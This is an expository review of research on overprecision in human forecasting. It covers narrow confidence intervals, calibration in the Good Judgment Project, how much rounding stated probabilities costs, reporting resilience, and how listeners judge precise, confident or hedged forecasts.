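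People may also give narrow ranges because wide ones are not much use. McKenzie and colleagues illustrate Yaniv and Foster's version of this idea with two estimates of a house's selling price, $480,000–$520,000 and $200,000–$800,000. If the house sells for $525,000, only the wide range contains the price, but many people would prefer the narrow one because it would have been more helpful to a buyer deciding what to bid. Yaniv and Foster concluded that people trade accuracy against informativeness, both when they give ranges and when they judge other people's.

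It is reasonable to prefer the narrow range here. If both were 90% ranges, the interval score would give the narrow one a loss of 140 (in thousands of dollars) and the wide one a loss of 600. The problem is that the speaker claimed 90% confidence. A forecaster who wants to be helpful could give the narrow range and say she is only 50% sure of it.

Some evidence suggests that people don't fully believe the percentage they attach to their ranges. McKenzie and colleagues cite several studies in which people estimated how many of their own ranges contained the true value. Their estimates fell between the stated probability and the actual hit rate. For example, someone whose 90% ranges contain the true value 45% of the time might guess that they do so 65% of the time. Of the 45-point gap, 25 points would then come from giving ranges he doesn't expect to be right 90% of the time, and 20 from overestimating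 how often they are right.

The wish to be informative can't fully explain the narrow ranges either. Soll and colleagues used a proper scoring rule, under which participants earned the most by reporting what they believed, and the participants were still overprecise. But the average bonus was under a dollar, which may not be enough to overcome a lifelong habit of trying to be helpful.

Everyday feedback probably strengthens that habit, because any reward for sounding confident can come long before the penalty for being wrong. Yaniv and Foster pointed out that a listener can see at once whether a range is narrow, but may have to wait years to learn whether it was right, and needs many of an expert's ranges to judge her calibration.

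### Does the question format create the effect?

Some psychologists object that the experiments exaggerate overprecision by making people produce ranges. According to *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, people are strongly overconfident about ranges they produce themselves, but show little or no overconfidence when they are given a range and asked how likely it is to contain the truth. If their beliefs were really too narrow, they should be overconfident in both cases.

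The proposed explanation is that people answer by calling a few possible values to mind. *The samplr package* traces this idea to the psychologists Juslin, Winman and Hansson. In a simple version, a person thinks of n plausible values and gives the lowest and highest as her range. Even if the values are a fair sample of the possibilities, the range will on average cover only (n − 1)/(n + 1) of those possibilities. With four values, that is 60%. She would need 19 to reach 90%, and few people think of that many before answering. But if someone gives her a range and she estimates its probability from the share of her four values that fall inside it, her estimate will be rough but right on average.

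This explains how someone with sound knowledge could produce ranges that are far too narrow, but the problem remains. Moore and Healy reply that different ways of asking change the degree of overprecision without turning it into underprecision. Soll and colleagues gave participants bins instead of asking them to produce ranges, and the participants were still overconfident by about ten points. The auditors in the table are a partial exception, because their 50% and 80% ranges contained the truth more often than stated, but they had received detailed training.

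The objection also matters less for experts who speak in public. An economist who says that growth will be "between 2% and 3%" has produced that range herself, and people do worst when they produce a range rather than evaluate one they are given. A colleague could help by asking her separately how likely growth is to be below 2% or above 3%.

### Better calibration in the geopolitical tournament

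The volunteers in the Good Judgment Project were only 2.1 percentage points more confident than they were accurate. Moore and colleagues compare this gap with an average of 9 points in a review of earlier studies and 12 points among the political experts in Tetlock's 2005 book. Those experts were over 20 points too confident on long-term questions in their own fields, but only about 3 points too confident on short-term questions outside them.

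The volunteers' confidence and accuracy also rose together as a question's closing date approached and more news came in, though a small gap remained between them. Moore and colleagues cite an older study in which, by contrast, psychologists who read more of a patient's life history became surer of their diagnoses without becoming proportionately more accurate. The worst forecasts in the tournament were those above 95% made soon after a question opened. Forecasters who rated themselves as more expert on a question were not reliably better calibrated on it.

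In the tournament, these forecasters gave probabilities for outcomes that the sponsor had already defined, such as whether a certain cardinal would be the next pope. They never had to choose the two ends of a range, so their results don't show that they would also give good 90% ranges. If people are better at judging possibilities than at producing ranges, we would expect them to do well in the tournament's format.

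Moore and colleagues can't say exactly why the volunteers did so well. Calibration was good from the start and no better among people in their third year than among those in their first, so practice and feedback may not be the reason. Even the untrained volunteers working alone did better than the average in earlier studies.

### What reduces overprecision

The tournament did establish that training helps, because the researchers assigned it at random. The hour-long course taught people to ask how often similar events had happened in the past, to average several opinions, and to use statistical models where they fit. It also warned them about both overconfidence and excessive caution, and gave them a practice test that compared their confidence with their accuracy. This table shows by how many percentage points confidence exceeded accuracy in each group:

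| | No training | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| Working in a team | 2.8 | 0.7 |

For people working alone, the hour of training more than halved overconfidence, and the effect lasted through the forecasting year. The training mainly lowered their confidence (63.5% instead of 64.9%) and slightly raised their accuracy. Teams helped by raising accuracy instead, from 60.7% to 62.9% among the untrained. Within teams, training made about as large a difference as it did for people working alone, but that difference was not statistically significant by itself.

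These gains are small in absolute terms because there was little overconfidence to remove. We don't know whether the same hour of training would much help someone whose 90% ranges contain the right answer 44% of the time. Earlier training programmes were less successful. One gave people 45 minutes of instruction and then 22 hour-long test sessions. Moore and colleagues report that the benefits of such programmes faded and carried over poorly to other tasks.

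A simple remedy for narrow ranges is to divide all the possible values into bins and ask for a probability for each, adding up to 100%, instead of asking for a low and a high value. A forecaster asked when something will happen would then have to give a probability for "after 2045", which she might otherwise never consider. Soll and colleagues report that Haran, Moore and Morewedge, who developed this method in 2010, got better calibrated answers with it than by asking for a single range. The tournament used a similar format, requiring a probability for every outcome.

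Assigning probabilities to bins doesn't remove overprecision. Soll and colleagues still found a ten-point gap. McKenzie and colleagues also describe a study in which finance students assigned probabilities to six bins for changes in stock prices. The graduate students were more overconfident than the undergraduates, even though they presumably knew more finance.

Discussion among experts can widen ranges too. *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts in understanding risks to ecosystem services in New Zealand bays* reports that experts were less certain of their estimates after a workshop than before it. Wider ranges are probably an improvement when people's ranges start out too narrow, but only a comparison with the true values can show whether the new ranges are wide enough.

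Feedback doesn't reliably reduce overconfidence. In *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, 69 trainee doctors diagnosed cases and rated their confidence, and about half of them received feedback on their performance. Feedback had no significant effect on their overconfidence across all the cases. In an exploratory analysis that may explain why, the doctors with feedback gave an average confidence rating of 5.90 on cases they got right, against 6.49 for those without. On cases they got wrong, the ratings were 5.11 and 5.30, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If this pattern is real, feedback lowered the doctors' confidence more in their correct diagnoses than in their wrong ones, which made their confidence a worse guide to which diagnoses to trust.

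## How fine a stated probability can usefully be

Many people who accept forecasts in numbers still object to a number like 12%. They ask how someone relying on judgement could know that the chance is 12% rather than 10% or 15%. Mark Lowenthal, a scholar with three decades of experience in US intelligence, makes this argument in a leading textbook on the subject, warning that numbers suggest a precision that doesn't exist. In his view, a 7-in-10 chance differs from a 6-in-10 chance only in the analyst's greater conviction, which is a gut feeling. The US National Intelligence Council similarly said in 2007 that it put its probabilities into words because exact figures would imply more rigour than it intended.

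Lowenthal is right that the difference is one of conviction, but conviction can carry information. A reader who is told only that two events are "likely" loses information if the events an analyst rates at 7 in 10 happen more often than those she rates at 6 in 10, but not if they happen equally often. Vague words could even improve a forecast, because analysts tend to be overconfident and replacing "98%" with "very likely" might tone down a forecast that was too extreme.

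Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested how fine a stated probability can usefully be, using 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions from the Good Judgment Project. They divided the scale from 0% to 100% into equal bins, moved every forecast to the middle of its bin, and compared the Brier scores before and after. With three bins, for example, every forecast above 67% becomes 83.3%.

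They chose the numbers of bins to match the ways in which US intelligence reports express uncertainty. The official list of phrases, from "remote" to "almost certain", has seven levels. "Low", "moderate" and "high confidence" make three. A report that merely says "we judge that" something is so tells readers only that it is more likely true than false, which amounts to two bins. This table shows by what percentage rounding worsened the scores, with the mean across questions first and the median in brackets:

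| | Mean score before rounding | Seven bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 0.153 | 1.9% (1.2%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 31.4% (22.1%) |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% (0.2%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 15.0% (9.9%) |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.136 | 3.3% (2.4%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 48.6% (30.1%) |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 40.4% (10.2%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

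Rounding made every group's forecasts less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy. When forecasts were rounded into seven bins, ordinary forecasters' losses were small, and a couple of those losses could be due to chance.

The means are much larger than the medians because Friedman and colleagues calculated the percentage change for each question and then averaged those percentages. If a group puts 98% on an event that happens, its score is 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 83.3% raises the score to 0.028, about 69 times as much. If the group had said 70%, the same rounding would have improved its score from 0.09 to 0.028, a gain of 69%. Rounding can worsen a score by thousands of percent but can't improve it by more than 100%, so a few questions that forecasters found easy can pull the mean far above the median. Superforecasters found many questions easy, and their median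 score was only 0.032.

### What rounding costs

The cost of rounding follows from the formula for the expected Brier score, p(1 − p) + (r − p)², where p is the event's probability and r the stated one. Rounding p to r adds the second term, which is the square of the rounding distance:

| Forecast | Rounded to | Expected score before | Expected score after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 83.3% | 0.029 | 0.048 | 64% |
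| 60% | 50% | 0.24 | 0.25 | 4% |
| 12% | 10% | 0.1056 | 0.1060 | 0.4% |

Small errors in a stated probability add very little to a forecaster's score because the errors are squared. Aldous calls this a second-order effect, since halving an error cuts what it adds to the score to a quarter. The loss looks larger near 0% or 100%, where a good forecaster's score is already close to zero, than near 50%, where most of the score comes from uncertainty she can't avoid.

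Rounding into three bins moves a forecast by at most a sixth of the scale, so by the formula it adds at most 0.028 to a calibrated forecaster's expected score. Compared with the superforecasters' mean score of 0.093, that is a loss of at most 30%. If the superforecasters were well calibrated, this is a better guide than the 236% to how much information a three-level scale loses.

The calculation does not require anyone to know the true probability of an event. Some of the events that a forecaster puts at 12% may have a true probability of 5%, and others 20%. As long as 12% of them happen, rounding them all to 10% adds 0.0004 to her average score. Even if her judgement is rough, rounding adds further error.

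If a forecaster is overconfident, however, rounding can help. Only 84% of the tournament forecasts made with complete certainty came true. Rounding them to 92.9%, the middle of the top bin out of seven, would have reduced the average loss from 0.16 to 0.142. Friedman and colleagues found signs of this in the top and bottom bins, where rounding improved the median score of forecasters as a whole by 0.5%, or by 7.5% under the logarithmic score. Rounding helped by making these forecasts less extreme, not by making them coarser. A forecast of 84%, which is finer than seven bins allow, would have scored better still.

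Where the bins are placed can matter as much as how many there are. In 2015 the US Director of National Intelligence adopted a scale with seven unequal bins, in which "almost certain" covers only 95% to 99%. The superforecasters' mean loss was 6.1% on this scale, compared with 40.4% with equal bins. The official scale rounds a 99% forecast to 97%, which worsens its expected score by 4%, while equal bins round it to 92.9%, which worsens the score by 38%.

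The Brier score may understate the value of fine distinctions near 0% and 100%, where the logarithmic score is much stricter. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, shows that when the true probability is p, a small error d adds about d²/(2p(1 − p)) to the expected logarithmic penalty, so being one percentage point off adds about 25 times as much at 1% as at 50%. Stating a 0.1% risk as 1% adds less than 0.0001 to the expected Brier score, but an insurer who relied on the 1% figure would charge ten times too much.

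### How many steps forecasters can tell apart

Friedman and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of bins that forecasts could be rounded into without a statistically detectable loss at the median. Across 375 questions, the average was 6.1 bins, and on 42% of the questions it was more than seven. When they repeated the analysis for each forecaster, the average superforecaster could use 11.3 bins, or steps of about nine percentage points. For an average man who was not a superforecaster, their simplest regression implies about 3.6 bins, fewer than the seven levels of the official phrases.

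Education and skill with numbers made no detectable difference to this count once Friedman and colleagues had allowed for accuracy. The hour of training in probability added about two thirds of a bin, and working in a team added about half a bin. People who often gave numbers other than multiples of ten did not have detectably higher counts than those who rarely did. So hearing someone say "37%" isn't enough to conclude that they can tell 37% from 40%.

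These counts are probably too low, because small losses are hard to detect. If a forecaster's 12% forecasts come true exactly 12% of the time, we would need about 4,200 independent events to show with reasonable confidence that she scores better by saying 12% than by saying 10%. The tournament had 380 questions. Forecasters who answered more questions had higher counts, but Friedman and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of experience from that of having more data.

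Gregory Lewis (2020), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, gives the same explanation for an earlier result from the tournament. Rounding to the nearest ten points made superforecasters significantly less accurate, but rounding to the nearest five did not. Lewis argues that people probably have imprecise estimates that become more precise with skill, rather than a set of evenly spaced probabilities that grows as they improve. Superforecasters also like to give numbers such as 12% or 13%. If they could only distinguish steps of five points, this habit would add noise to their forecasts and be one of the few things they did worse than everyone else. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't establish how much the last digit improves a forecast.

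We can measure that more directly by comparing the part of each forecast that rounding removes with what happened. Let r be the rounded forecast, ε the part removed (two points if 12% becomes 10%), and X the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Keeping the digits instead of rounding changes the average Brier score by

average of ε² − 2 × average of ε(X − r)

MacKay applies the same algebra to forecasters who depart from a historical frequency. He compares the squared departures to a stake that pays off only if the departures go in the same direction as the results.

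For example, a forecaster might put half of her events at 8% and the other half at 12%, all of which round to 10%. The table shows what her extra digits do to her score:

| How often the "8%" events happen | How often the "12%" events happen | Effect of keeping the digits |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 12% | score improves by 0.0004 |
| 9% | 11% | no change |
| 10% | 10% | score worsens by 0.0004 |

The digits are worth keeping if the real difference between the two groups is more than half the difference she claims. In the last row they are false precision in the strict sense, and they harm her only by the same small amount that good digits would have helped.

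We can also measure the precision of a set of forecasts by adding random noise to them and finding the smallest amount that noticeably worsens the score. This avoids two problems with rounding. In a small set, rounding makes the score rise and fall erratically, because some forecasts happen to land nearer the outcome. Rounding so coarsely that every forecast becomes 50% also makes anyone who was doing worse than chance appear to improve. If we add the noise to the logarithm of the odds, each doubling of the odds counts as an equal step, so going from 50% to 67% is as large a step as going from 99% to 99.5%.

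But the noise test can't tell us whether the digits carry information. If x is the natural logarithm of the odds that a forecaster gives, her logarithmic loss is

ln(1 + eˣ) − xX

Noise that is as likely to raise x as to lower it leaves the second term unchanged on average, and the first term doesn't contain the outcome. So the average damage to her score depends only on the probabilities she stated, and it would be the same if she had invented them. The Brier score has a similar problem. Noise of a given size, in percentage points, adds the same amount on average to everyone's score, except where it would push a forecast below 0% or above 100%. To learn whether a forecaster's digits mean anything, we have to compare them with outcomes, as the rounding tests do.

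### Limits of the tournament evidence

The forecasters in Friedman and colleagues' data answered on average 76 days before a question closed. The results were similar for shorter and longer horizons within the tournament, and they did not depend on near-certain forecasts made in the last two weeks. But we can't directly extend them to events decades away. Although the arithmetic of rounding still holds for a calibrated forecaster, no one has a track record at that range to show that she is calibrated. If she put an event at 12% when it deserved 40%, most of the avoidable loss would come from that mistake, even if she rounded to 10%.

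The researchers also did not randomly assign people to answer in numbers or in words. Everyone gave percentages, which the researchers rounded afterwards. Friedman and colleagues reply that analysts who choose a phrase from the official list must already decide roughly where their judgement falls on the scale. Nobody can score "high confidence" without first deciding whether it means 70% or 90%. This is a fair defence of the method, but it leaves open whether rounding would lose as much detail from analysts who think in words from the start as it did from volunteers who chose to spend their spare time on numerical forecasts.

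### Reporting how far a number might move

Even if 12% is more accurate than "about 10%", it may mislead, because listeners could take it to mean that the forecaster knows the probability to the nearest percentage point. Forecasters often round to avoid giving that impression, but rounding discards information and doesn't tell listeners how unsure the forecaster is. For example, listeners can't tell whether "about 10%" rules out 30%.

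Lewis proposes that forecasters keep the exact number and state its resilience, meaning how little they expect it to change with more evidence or thought. In one of his examples, a forecaster gives a 12% chance that the UN declares a famine in South Sudan this year and adds that another five hours of work would probably move the estimate by six points. When no better estimate is coming, a forecaster can compare herself with an imagined expert. She might say 12% and add that she is 95% sure the median superforecaster would say between 0% and 45%. A reader of the essay traced the concept of resilience to a 1977 paper by the philosopher Brian Skyrms.

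Two identical probabilities can differ greatly in resilience, which is how well they hold up as you learn more. You might give a 50% chance that a coin will land heads and a 50% chance that it is now before noon in a town you have never heard of. A few seconds on the internet would move the second figure almost to 0% or 100%, while hours of study would hardly move the first.

Resilience makes no difference to the score, since a firm 12% and a shaky 12% have the same expected loss. It does help people decide whether to look into a question further. Imagine a charity that would pay for famine prevention if the risk were above 15%. If five more hours of work would take the estimate to either 6% or 18%, there is an even chance that the work would change the decision. If it would only take the estimate to 11% or 13%, the charity can save itself the trouble. (The forecaster can't say in advance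 which way she will move on average. If she expected to end up higher, she should already be giving a higher number.)

Lewis argues that if a decision depends on whether the risk is 10% or 12%, that is a reason to improve the estimate, though some people will object that nobody should trust it enough to act on it. If there is no time, or more study doesn't help, the charity still has to decide, and it will do slightly better on average with the unrounded number. Rounding errors also carry through into later calculations. If the value of preventing a famine is proportional to its risk, using 10% instead of 12% makes the programme look a sixth less valuable than it should.

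Readers of the essay raised two practical objections. One was that such statements are clumsy, especially in publications for the general public. Lewis partly agrees. Someone going into town can say "back in quarter of an hour-ish", and a friend gains nothing from hearing that the best guess is 13 minutes and might change by three. But he thinks the extra words are worthwhile when the stakes are high, such as when estimating how many deaths a costly COVID-19 policy would prevent.

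The other objection was that listeners will focus on the number and ignore the qualification. A man in a pub who hears "12.4%" may assume the speaker is an expert, and may trust him over someone who knows more about the country but less about stating probabilities. Lewis replies that people will anchor on whatever number they hear, so it may as well be the most accurate one. A speaker can also say "roughly 12%", and needn't be exact about the resilience. Lewis concedes that a round number will convey the speaker's meaning better to some audiences. Neither side had data on how listeners react. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) studied this question with national security professionals in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*.

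Some forecasters prefer to give a range for the probability itself, such as "30–50%". This is shorter but ambiguous unless they explain it. Several of the essay's readers take the range to mean where the speaker's estimate would probably end up after more thought, which makes it another way of reporting resilience. Others doubt that a person's beliefs justify a single number at all, which is a question about rationality more than communication.

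A statement of resilience is itself a forecast and can be overconfident. A forecaster who says that five hours of work would typically move her estimates by six points can test this by doing the work on a sample of them. If they typically move by twenty points, she was too sure of her first numbers, even if 12% of the events she first put at 12% happen.

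## How listeners judge exact and hedged forecasts

Most people who hear a forecast know nothing about the forecaster's record, so they judge her by how she talks. People watching an economist on television, for example, go by how sure she sounds and whether she says "3.4%" or "about 3%". Psychologists can quickly measure how reliable she seems by asking people whether they trust her. Most experiments on trust don't compare forecasts with what happened, which would be needed to learn how reliable the forecaster is.

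### Exact numbers and confidence as signs of expertise

In 2014 the psychologists Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer published two experiments on unrounded numbers. In one, participants read answers that others had supposedly given to geography questions. Some answers went to two decimal places, such as 20.85 miles, and others to the nearest mile, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*. Participants thought the people who gave more digits were more confident.

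The other experiment tested whose advice people wanted. According to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*, 163 paid participants guessed the prices of goods in a game like the television show *The Price Is Right*. They saw suggestions from an audience, such as "$60" or "$63", and chose which audience members would advise them in later rounds. They preferred those who had given more precise figures.

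This preference has some basis, because people's estimates do tend to be more accurate when they give more significant figures, even after allowing for how confident they say they are. Someone who says "$63" rather than "about $60", for example, may have seen the price tag. But anyone can add a digit, and forecasters in the geopolitical tournament who habitually gave numbers like 37% did not reliably show finer judgement. The Association for Psychological Science warns that charlatans could use false precision to seem expert, and Oppenheimer names sports pundits as notorious offenders.

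Zhang and Schwarz (2013) explain the effect through the rules of ordinary conversation. Listeners assume that a cooperative speaker gives only as much detail as she can justify and they can use, so they rely more on more precise statements. In Zhang and Schwarz's earlier experiments, listeners stopped doing this when they had reason to doubt the speaker's expertise or honesty. *Context, precision, and social perception* describes two experiments in which exact and approximate numbers gave different impressions of a speaker, but the impressions depended on the situation. So unrounded numbers may help an expert whom listeners already take seriously, but probably not one they distrust.

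Listeners also take confidence as a sign of competence. Psychologists call this the confidence heuristic and usually trace it to a 2004 paper by Price and Stone. *Do claims about certainty make estimates less certain?* (Teigen and Juanchich, 2024) reports that later studies, including a 2024 replication, have consistently supported the heuristic. It also cites experiments in which people often took narrow ranges as a sign of more certainty than wide ones, although narrow ranges are more likely to miss the true value. Giving ranges that are too narrow may therefore make a forecaster seem more competent, even though it makes her forecasts unreliable.

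The heuristic of trusting the more confident statement works well when a listener compares statements by one calibrated forecaster, but it can fail when he compares two forecasters. Suppose two advisers know equally much and are both right 70% of the time, but one claims to be 70% confident and the other 95%. A listener who picks the more confident adviser gets advice that is no more accurate, and he thinks the risk of error is 5% when it is 30%.

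### When sounding sure backfires

High confidence makes some listeners doubt a forecaster's expertise. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, gave people the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short quiz in which the answer that comes to mind first is usually wrong. People who did badly on the quiz saw high confidence as a sign of expertise. Those who did well tended to see it as a sign of incompetence, and rated moderately confident advisers as more expert. The difference disappeared when the situation seemed to allow certainty. For example, an astronomer can be sure of the date of an eclipse, but a pundit who is equally sure who will win next year's cup final probably doesn't understand how unpredictable football is.

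Palmeira and Heath also found that advisers seemed more expert when their confidence varied from one prediction to the next. An adviser could seem more expert even with lower average confidence, if she varied it more. This makes some sense, because a forecaster who always gives the same probability doesn't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. But varied confidence is only useful if the events given higher probabilities happen more often. A forecaster who chose between 60% and 90% by tossing a coin could vary just as much, but her forecasts wouldn't help listeners tell which events were more likely.

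Saying "I am certain" can also make a speaker less convincing. Teigen and Juanchich ran nine studies with 2,784 participants to compare claims marked as certain with plain statements. In the first study, Alfred says in a pub that one town is 50 miles away, and Bruno says "I am certain" that another is 50 miles away. Most participants (58%) thought Alfred seemed more confident. Across the studies, people often judged the "certain" statements less trustworthy and less reliable than the plain ones, and "I am certain" was less credible than "It is certain".

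One explanation is that people rarely say they are certain of something nobody disputes. A speaker who says "I am certain it's raining" suggests that someone disagrees, or that she is giving her judgement instead of reporting a fact. Listeners thought there was more consensus behind climate predictions when speakers left out the claim of certainty.

The word "certain" also makes numbers vaguer. Most participants took "200 lives will be saved" to mean exactly 200. In "it is certain that 200 will be saved", 200 could be a minimum, with the true figure anywhere from 200 to 600. An economist who says "it is certain that prices will rise by 3%" may be trying to sound exact, but some listeners will hear "at least 3%".

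These nine studies are weaker evidence against the confidence heuristic than they may appear. They compared "certain" with a flat assertion, which expresses no more doubt. When Bruno instead said he was *not* certain, a larger majority found Alfred more confident. So the studies show that plain assertion can sound surer than "certain", but not that listeners prefer modest forecasters. Palmeira and Heath's results are better evidence of that preference, though only among reflective people and where certainty seems out of place.

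### What admitting uncertainty costs

Experts often fear that people will stop trusting them if they admit uncertainty. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a field experiment with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Everyone saw an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. One group saw nothing else, and another also saw a range ("minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000"). A third group read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table shows their average ratings:

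| What people saw | How uncertain the number seemed | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and verbal warning | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

People who saw the range noticed the uncertainty, but trusted the number and its writers about as much as those who saw only the estimate. The verbal warning caused a large drop in trust in the number, about three quarters of a standard deviation. It lowered trust in the writers much less. In the second experiment, neither format significantly lowered trust in the source.

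Readers may be right to trust the number less after a warning that it could be "somewhat higher or lower", since that might mean 5% or 30%. The range showed that the estimate could be off by about 5%. But the words "minimum" and "maximum" overstated its certainty, because it was a 95% interval and the true figure could lie outside it. This overstatement may explain some of the trust that the range preserved.

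In the second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues varied the amount of uncertainty, using ranges half or twice as wide as before and warnings that the figure might be "slightly" or "a lot" higher or lower. Ranges still reduced trust less than verbal warnings did. But the amount of uncertainty had no statistically significant effect on how uncertain the number seemed. Readers seemed unable to tell whether a range was wide without other figures to compare it with.

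People prefer narrow estimates of a house price to wide ones when they see both, because they can easily tell which is more helpful. Each reader in this experiment saw only one range, which may explain the different result. An expert who gives an honest wide range may therefore lose little when she speaks alone, but more when she appears alongside someone who gives a narrower one. These experiments concerned present and past facts, so no one has shown that this holds for forecasts. People may be more forgiving of wide ranges about the future, where they expect uncertainty, or they may want reassurance more.

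### When an unlikely event happens

An expert's credibility also depends on whether the event she forecast happens. Jenkins, Harris and Lark published experiments in 2017 and 2018 in which forecasters gave an event a low probability and it then happened. People rated these forecasters as more credible if they had said "20%" than if they had said "unlikely". Before people learned the outcome, the format made no significant difference.

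Jenkins and colleagues looked only at forecasts that seemed to have failed, so their results alone don't show that experts should always use numbers to protect their reputations. Two later experiments, with 859 people in all, also included successful forecasts. Participants imagined that a financial adviser had used either a word or a percentage to tell them how likely a company's shares were to rise substantially. They also imagined that they had acted on the forecast and then gained or lost by it.

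When the adviser gave a low probability and the shares rose, people found her more credible if she had used a number, by 0.96 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.80 in the second. But when she gave a low probability and the shares fell, they found her more credible if she had said "unlikely", by 0.80 and 0.46 standard deviations. For high probabilities, it made no difference to her credibility whether she said "likely" or gave a figure of 70% or 75%.

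This is probably because listeners hear a forecast as advice. If an adviser says that shares are "unlikely to rise", she seems to be recommending against buying them. Saying that there is "a 20% chance" they will rise draws attention to the possible gain, which makes her recommendation less clear. Listeners therefore blame her less if the shares rise and give her less credit if they fall.

People paid little attention to the size of the probability. When researchers asked what percentage "unlikely" meant, the average answer was 48%, although some participants may have misunderstood the question. On that reading, the adviser had predicted a roughly even chance, yet people still blamed her when the shares rose. After controlling for whether the implied advice was clear and had turned out well, the researchers detected no relation between the adviser's credibility and the gap between the stated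 probability and the outcome.

Calibrated forecasters are at a disadvantage when listeners judge them on a single forecast. If an adviser gives some shares a 20% chance of rising, one in five of them should rise, but a client who hears only one of these forecasts will think she failed if that share rises.

### Do numbers create an illusion of rigour?

US intelligence agencies have feared that numbers make forecasts seem more rigorous than they are. If so, a president who reads "65%" might be more willing to order a raid than one who reads "likely", or less willing to wait for more information. A 2017 study by Friedman and colleagues tested this with 407 people on advanced military courses, most of them American officers, and with people recruited online.

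Participants read scenarios about rescuing hostages, launching a drone strike, or helping local forces fight insurgents. In one version of the hostage scenario, analysts think it "likely" that the hostages are at a certain compound, and "very likely" that special forces could bring them out alive if they are there. Half the participants saw phrases like these, and the others saw percentages, here 65% and 80%. Everyone then rated their support for acting and their support for waiting for more information, each on a seven-point scale.

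Numbers lowered support for action by an average of 0.45 points among 1,458 online participants. Among 208 of the officials, who saw all three scenarios, support fell by 0.10 points, a drop that could easily be due to chance. The other 199 officials saw only the version of the hostage scenario described above. Numbers lowered their average support for action from 5.33 to 4.52 and raised their support for waiting from 3.14 to 4.11.

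These results are strong evidence against the claim that numbers generally lead people to act, but weaker evidence that numbers make officials cautious. The first group of officials also showed a clear drop (0.92 points) in that version of the hostage scenario, but almost no average drop in the drone and insurgency scenarios.

Participants who read numbers may also have been given worse odds than those who read phrases. Friedman and colleagues converted each phrase to the middle of its official range, so an "unlikely" risk of harming civilians became a 35% risk. But they also cite a review in which people typically took "unlikely" to mean 16%, "likely" 69% and "very likely" 85%. Read that way, the phrases imply a 59% chance of rescuing the hostages and a 16% risk to civilians, compared with 52% and 35% for the numbers. All participants who read phrases saw them in order on a scale, which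 may have narrowed the gap. If it did not, the worse odds alone could have made people who read numbers more reluctant and hidden a small illusion of rigour.

In a second experiment, Friedman and colleagues tested how using numbers affects the people who make the judgements. They asked 35 questions, mostly about facts, such as whether Russia's economy grew in 2014, and randomly assigned people to answer in percentages or in seven official phrases. To compare the groups fairly, they translated each phrase into the average number that people meant by it, and rounded the percentages to the same seven values. Officials who used numbers had Brier scores 14% worse than officials who used phrases. The gap was 6% with the translations from the review.

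Extremity explains this gap. Officials who used numbers gave answers that were 26 percentage points away from 50% on average, compared with 19 for those who used phrases. Because the researchers had rounded everyone's answers to seven values, the experiment couldn't show any benefit from fineness. It therefore doesn't contradict the tournament data, in which rounding made good forecasters less accurate. The gap came mainly from the worst performers. Among people with better than median scores, the two formats did about equally well. (Friedman and colleagues also suggest that some people may have avoided "remote" and "almost certain" because they misunderstood how much of the scale those phrases covered.)

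Using numbers led weaker analysts to give more extreme answers, but it didn't make readers rush into action. The intelligence agencies may therefore have had more reason to worry about their analysts than about their readers.

### What experts gain by sounding sure

If listeners reward confidence and rarely check results, experts can gain by exaggerating. Suppose an adviser believes that a share has a 70% chance of rising, but saying "90%" would bring her an extra $1,000 in fees. If the share falls and the client notices that she was wrong, she would lose $10,000 more in future business than if she had said "70%". If clients always notice, exaggerating costs her $3,000 on average, which is more than the extra fees. If only one in five notices, it costs her $600 on average, and she comes out $400 ahead.

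Many researchers argue that advisers are overconfident because clients pay for confidence and don't penalise errors. If so, showing clients how accurate the advice was should help. Van Zant (2021), in *Strategically Overconfident (To a Fault)*, cites several studies in which people who received clear feedback about accuracy rewarded accurate advisers and punished overconfident ones. But people often don't seek out such feedback.

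Van Zant's work suggests that punishing advisers for overconfidence may not be enough to stop it. In four experiments and a survey of professional advisers, he compared the confidence people expressed when advising someone else with the confidence of people making similar judgements in private. Advisers were more overconfident, even after their clients had punished them for it. They deliberately expressed more confidence when they knew that others would assess their competence and when looking competent would benefit them. He found no sign that they had deceived themselves or were sincerely trying to be more helpful.

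Perhaps advisers are so used to benefiting from confidence that they don't notice when it stops helping them. The feedback in Van Zant's first experiment was also noisy, as it usually is in real life, so advisers may have found it hard to learn from. Either way, an organisation that wants honest probabilities could try to remove the reward for looking competent, for example by collecting forecasts privately and paying for accuracy over many questions.

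Experts who want to push listeners towards a particular belief instead have an incentive to be vague. In *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, Thaler, Toma and Wang (2024) had people tell others the chance of drawing a red ball from a box, using either a percentage or a word such as "probable". Only 14% chose words when they earned more if the receiver guessed accurately, but the share rose by 25 percentage points when they earned more if the receiver guessed high, or low. In a second experiment, academic researchers described study results to government policymakers, and a similar change in incentives made them 29 percentage points more likely to choose words.

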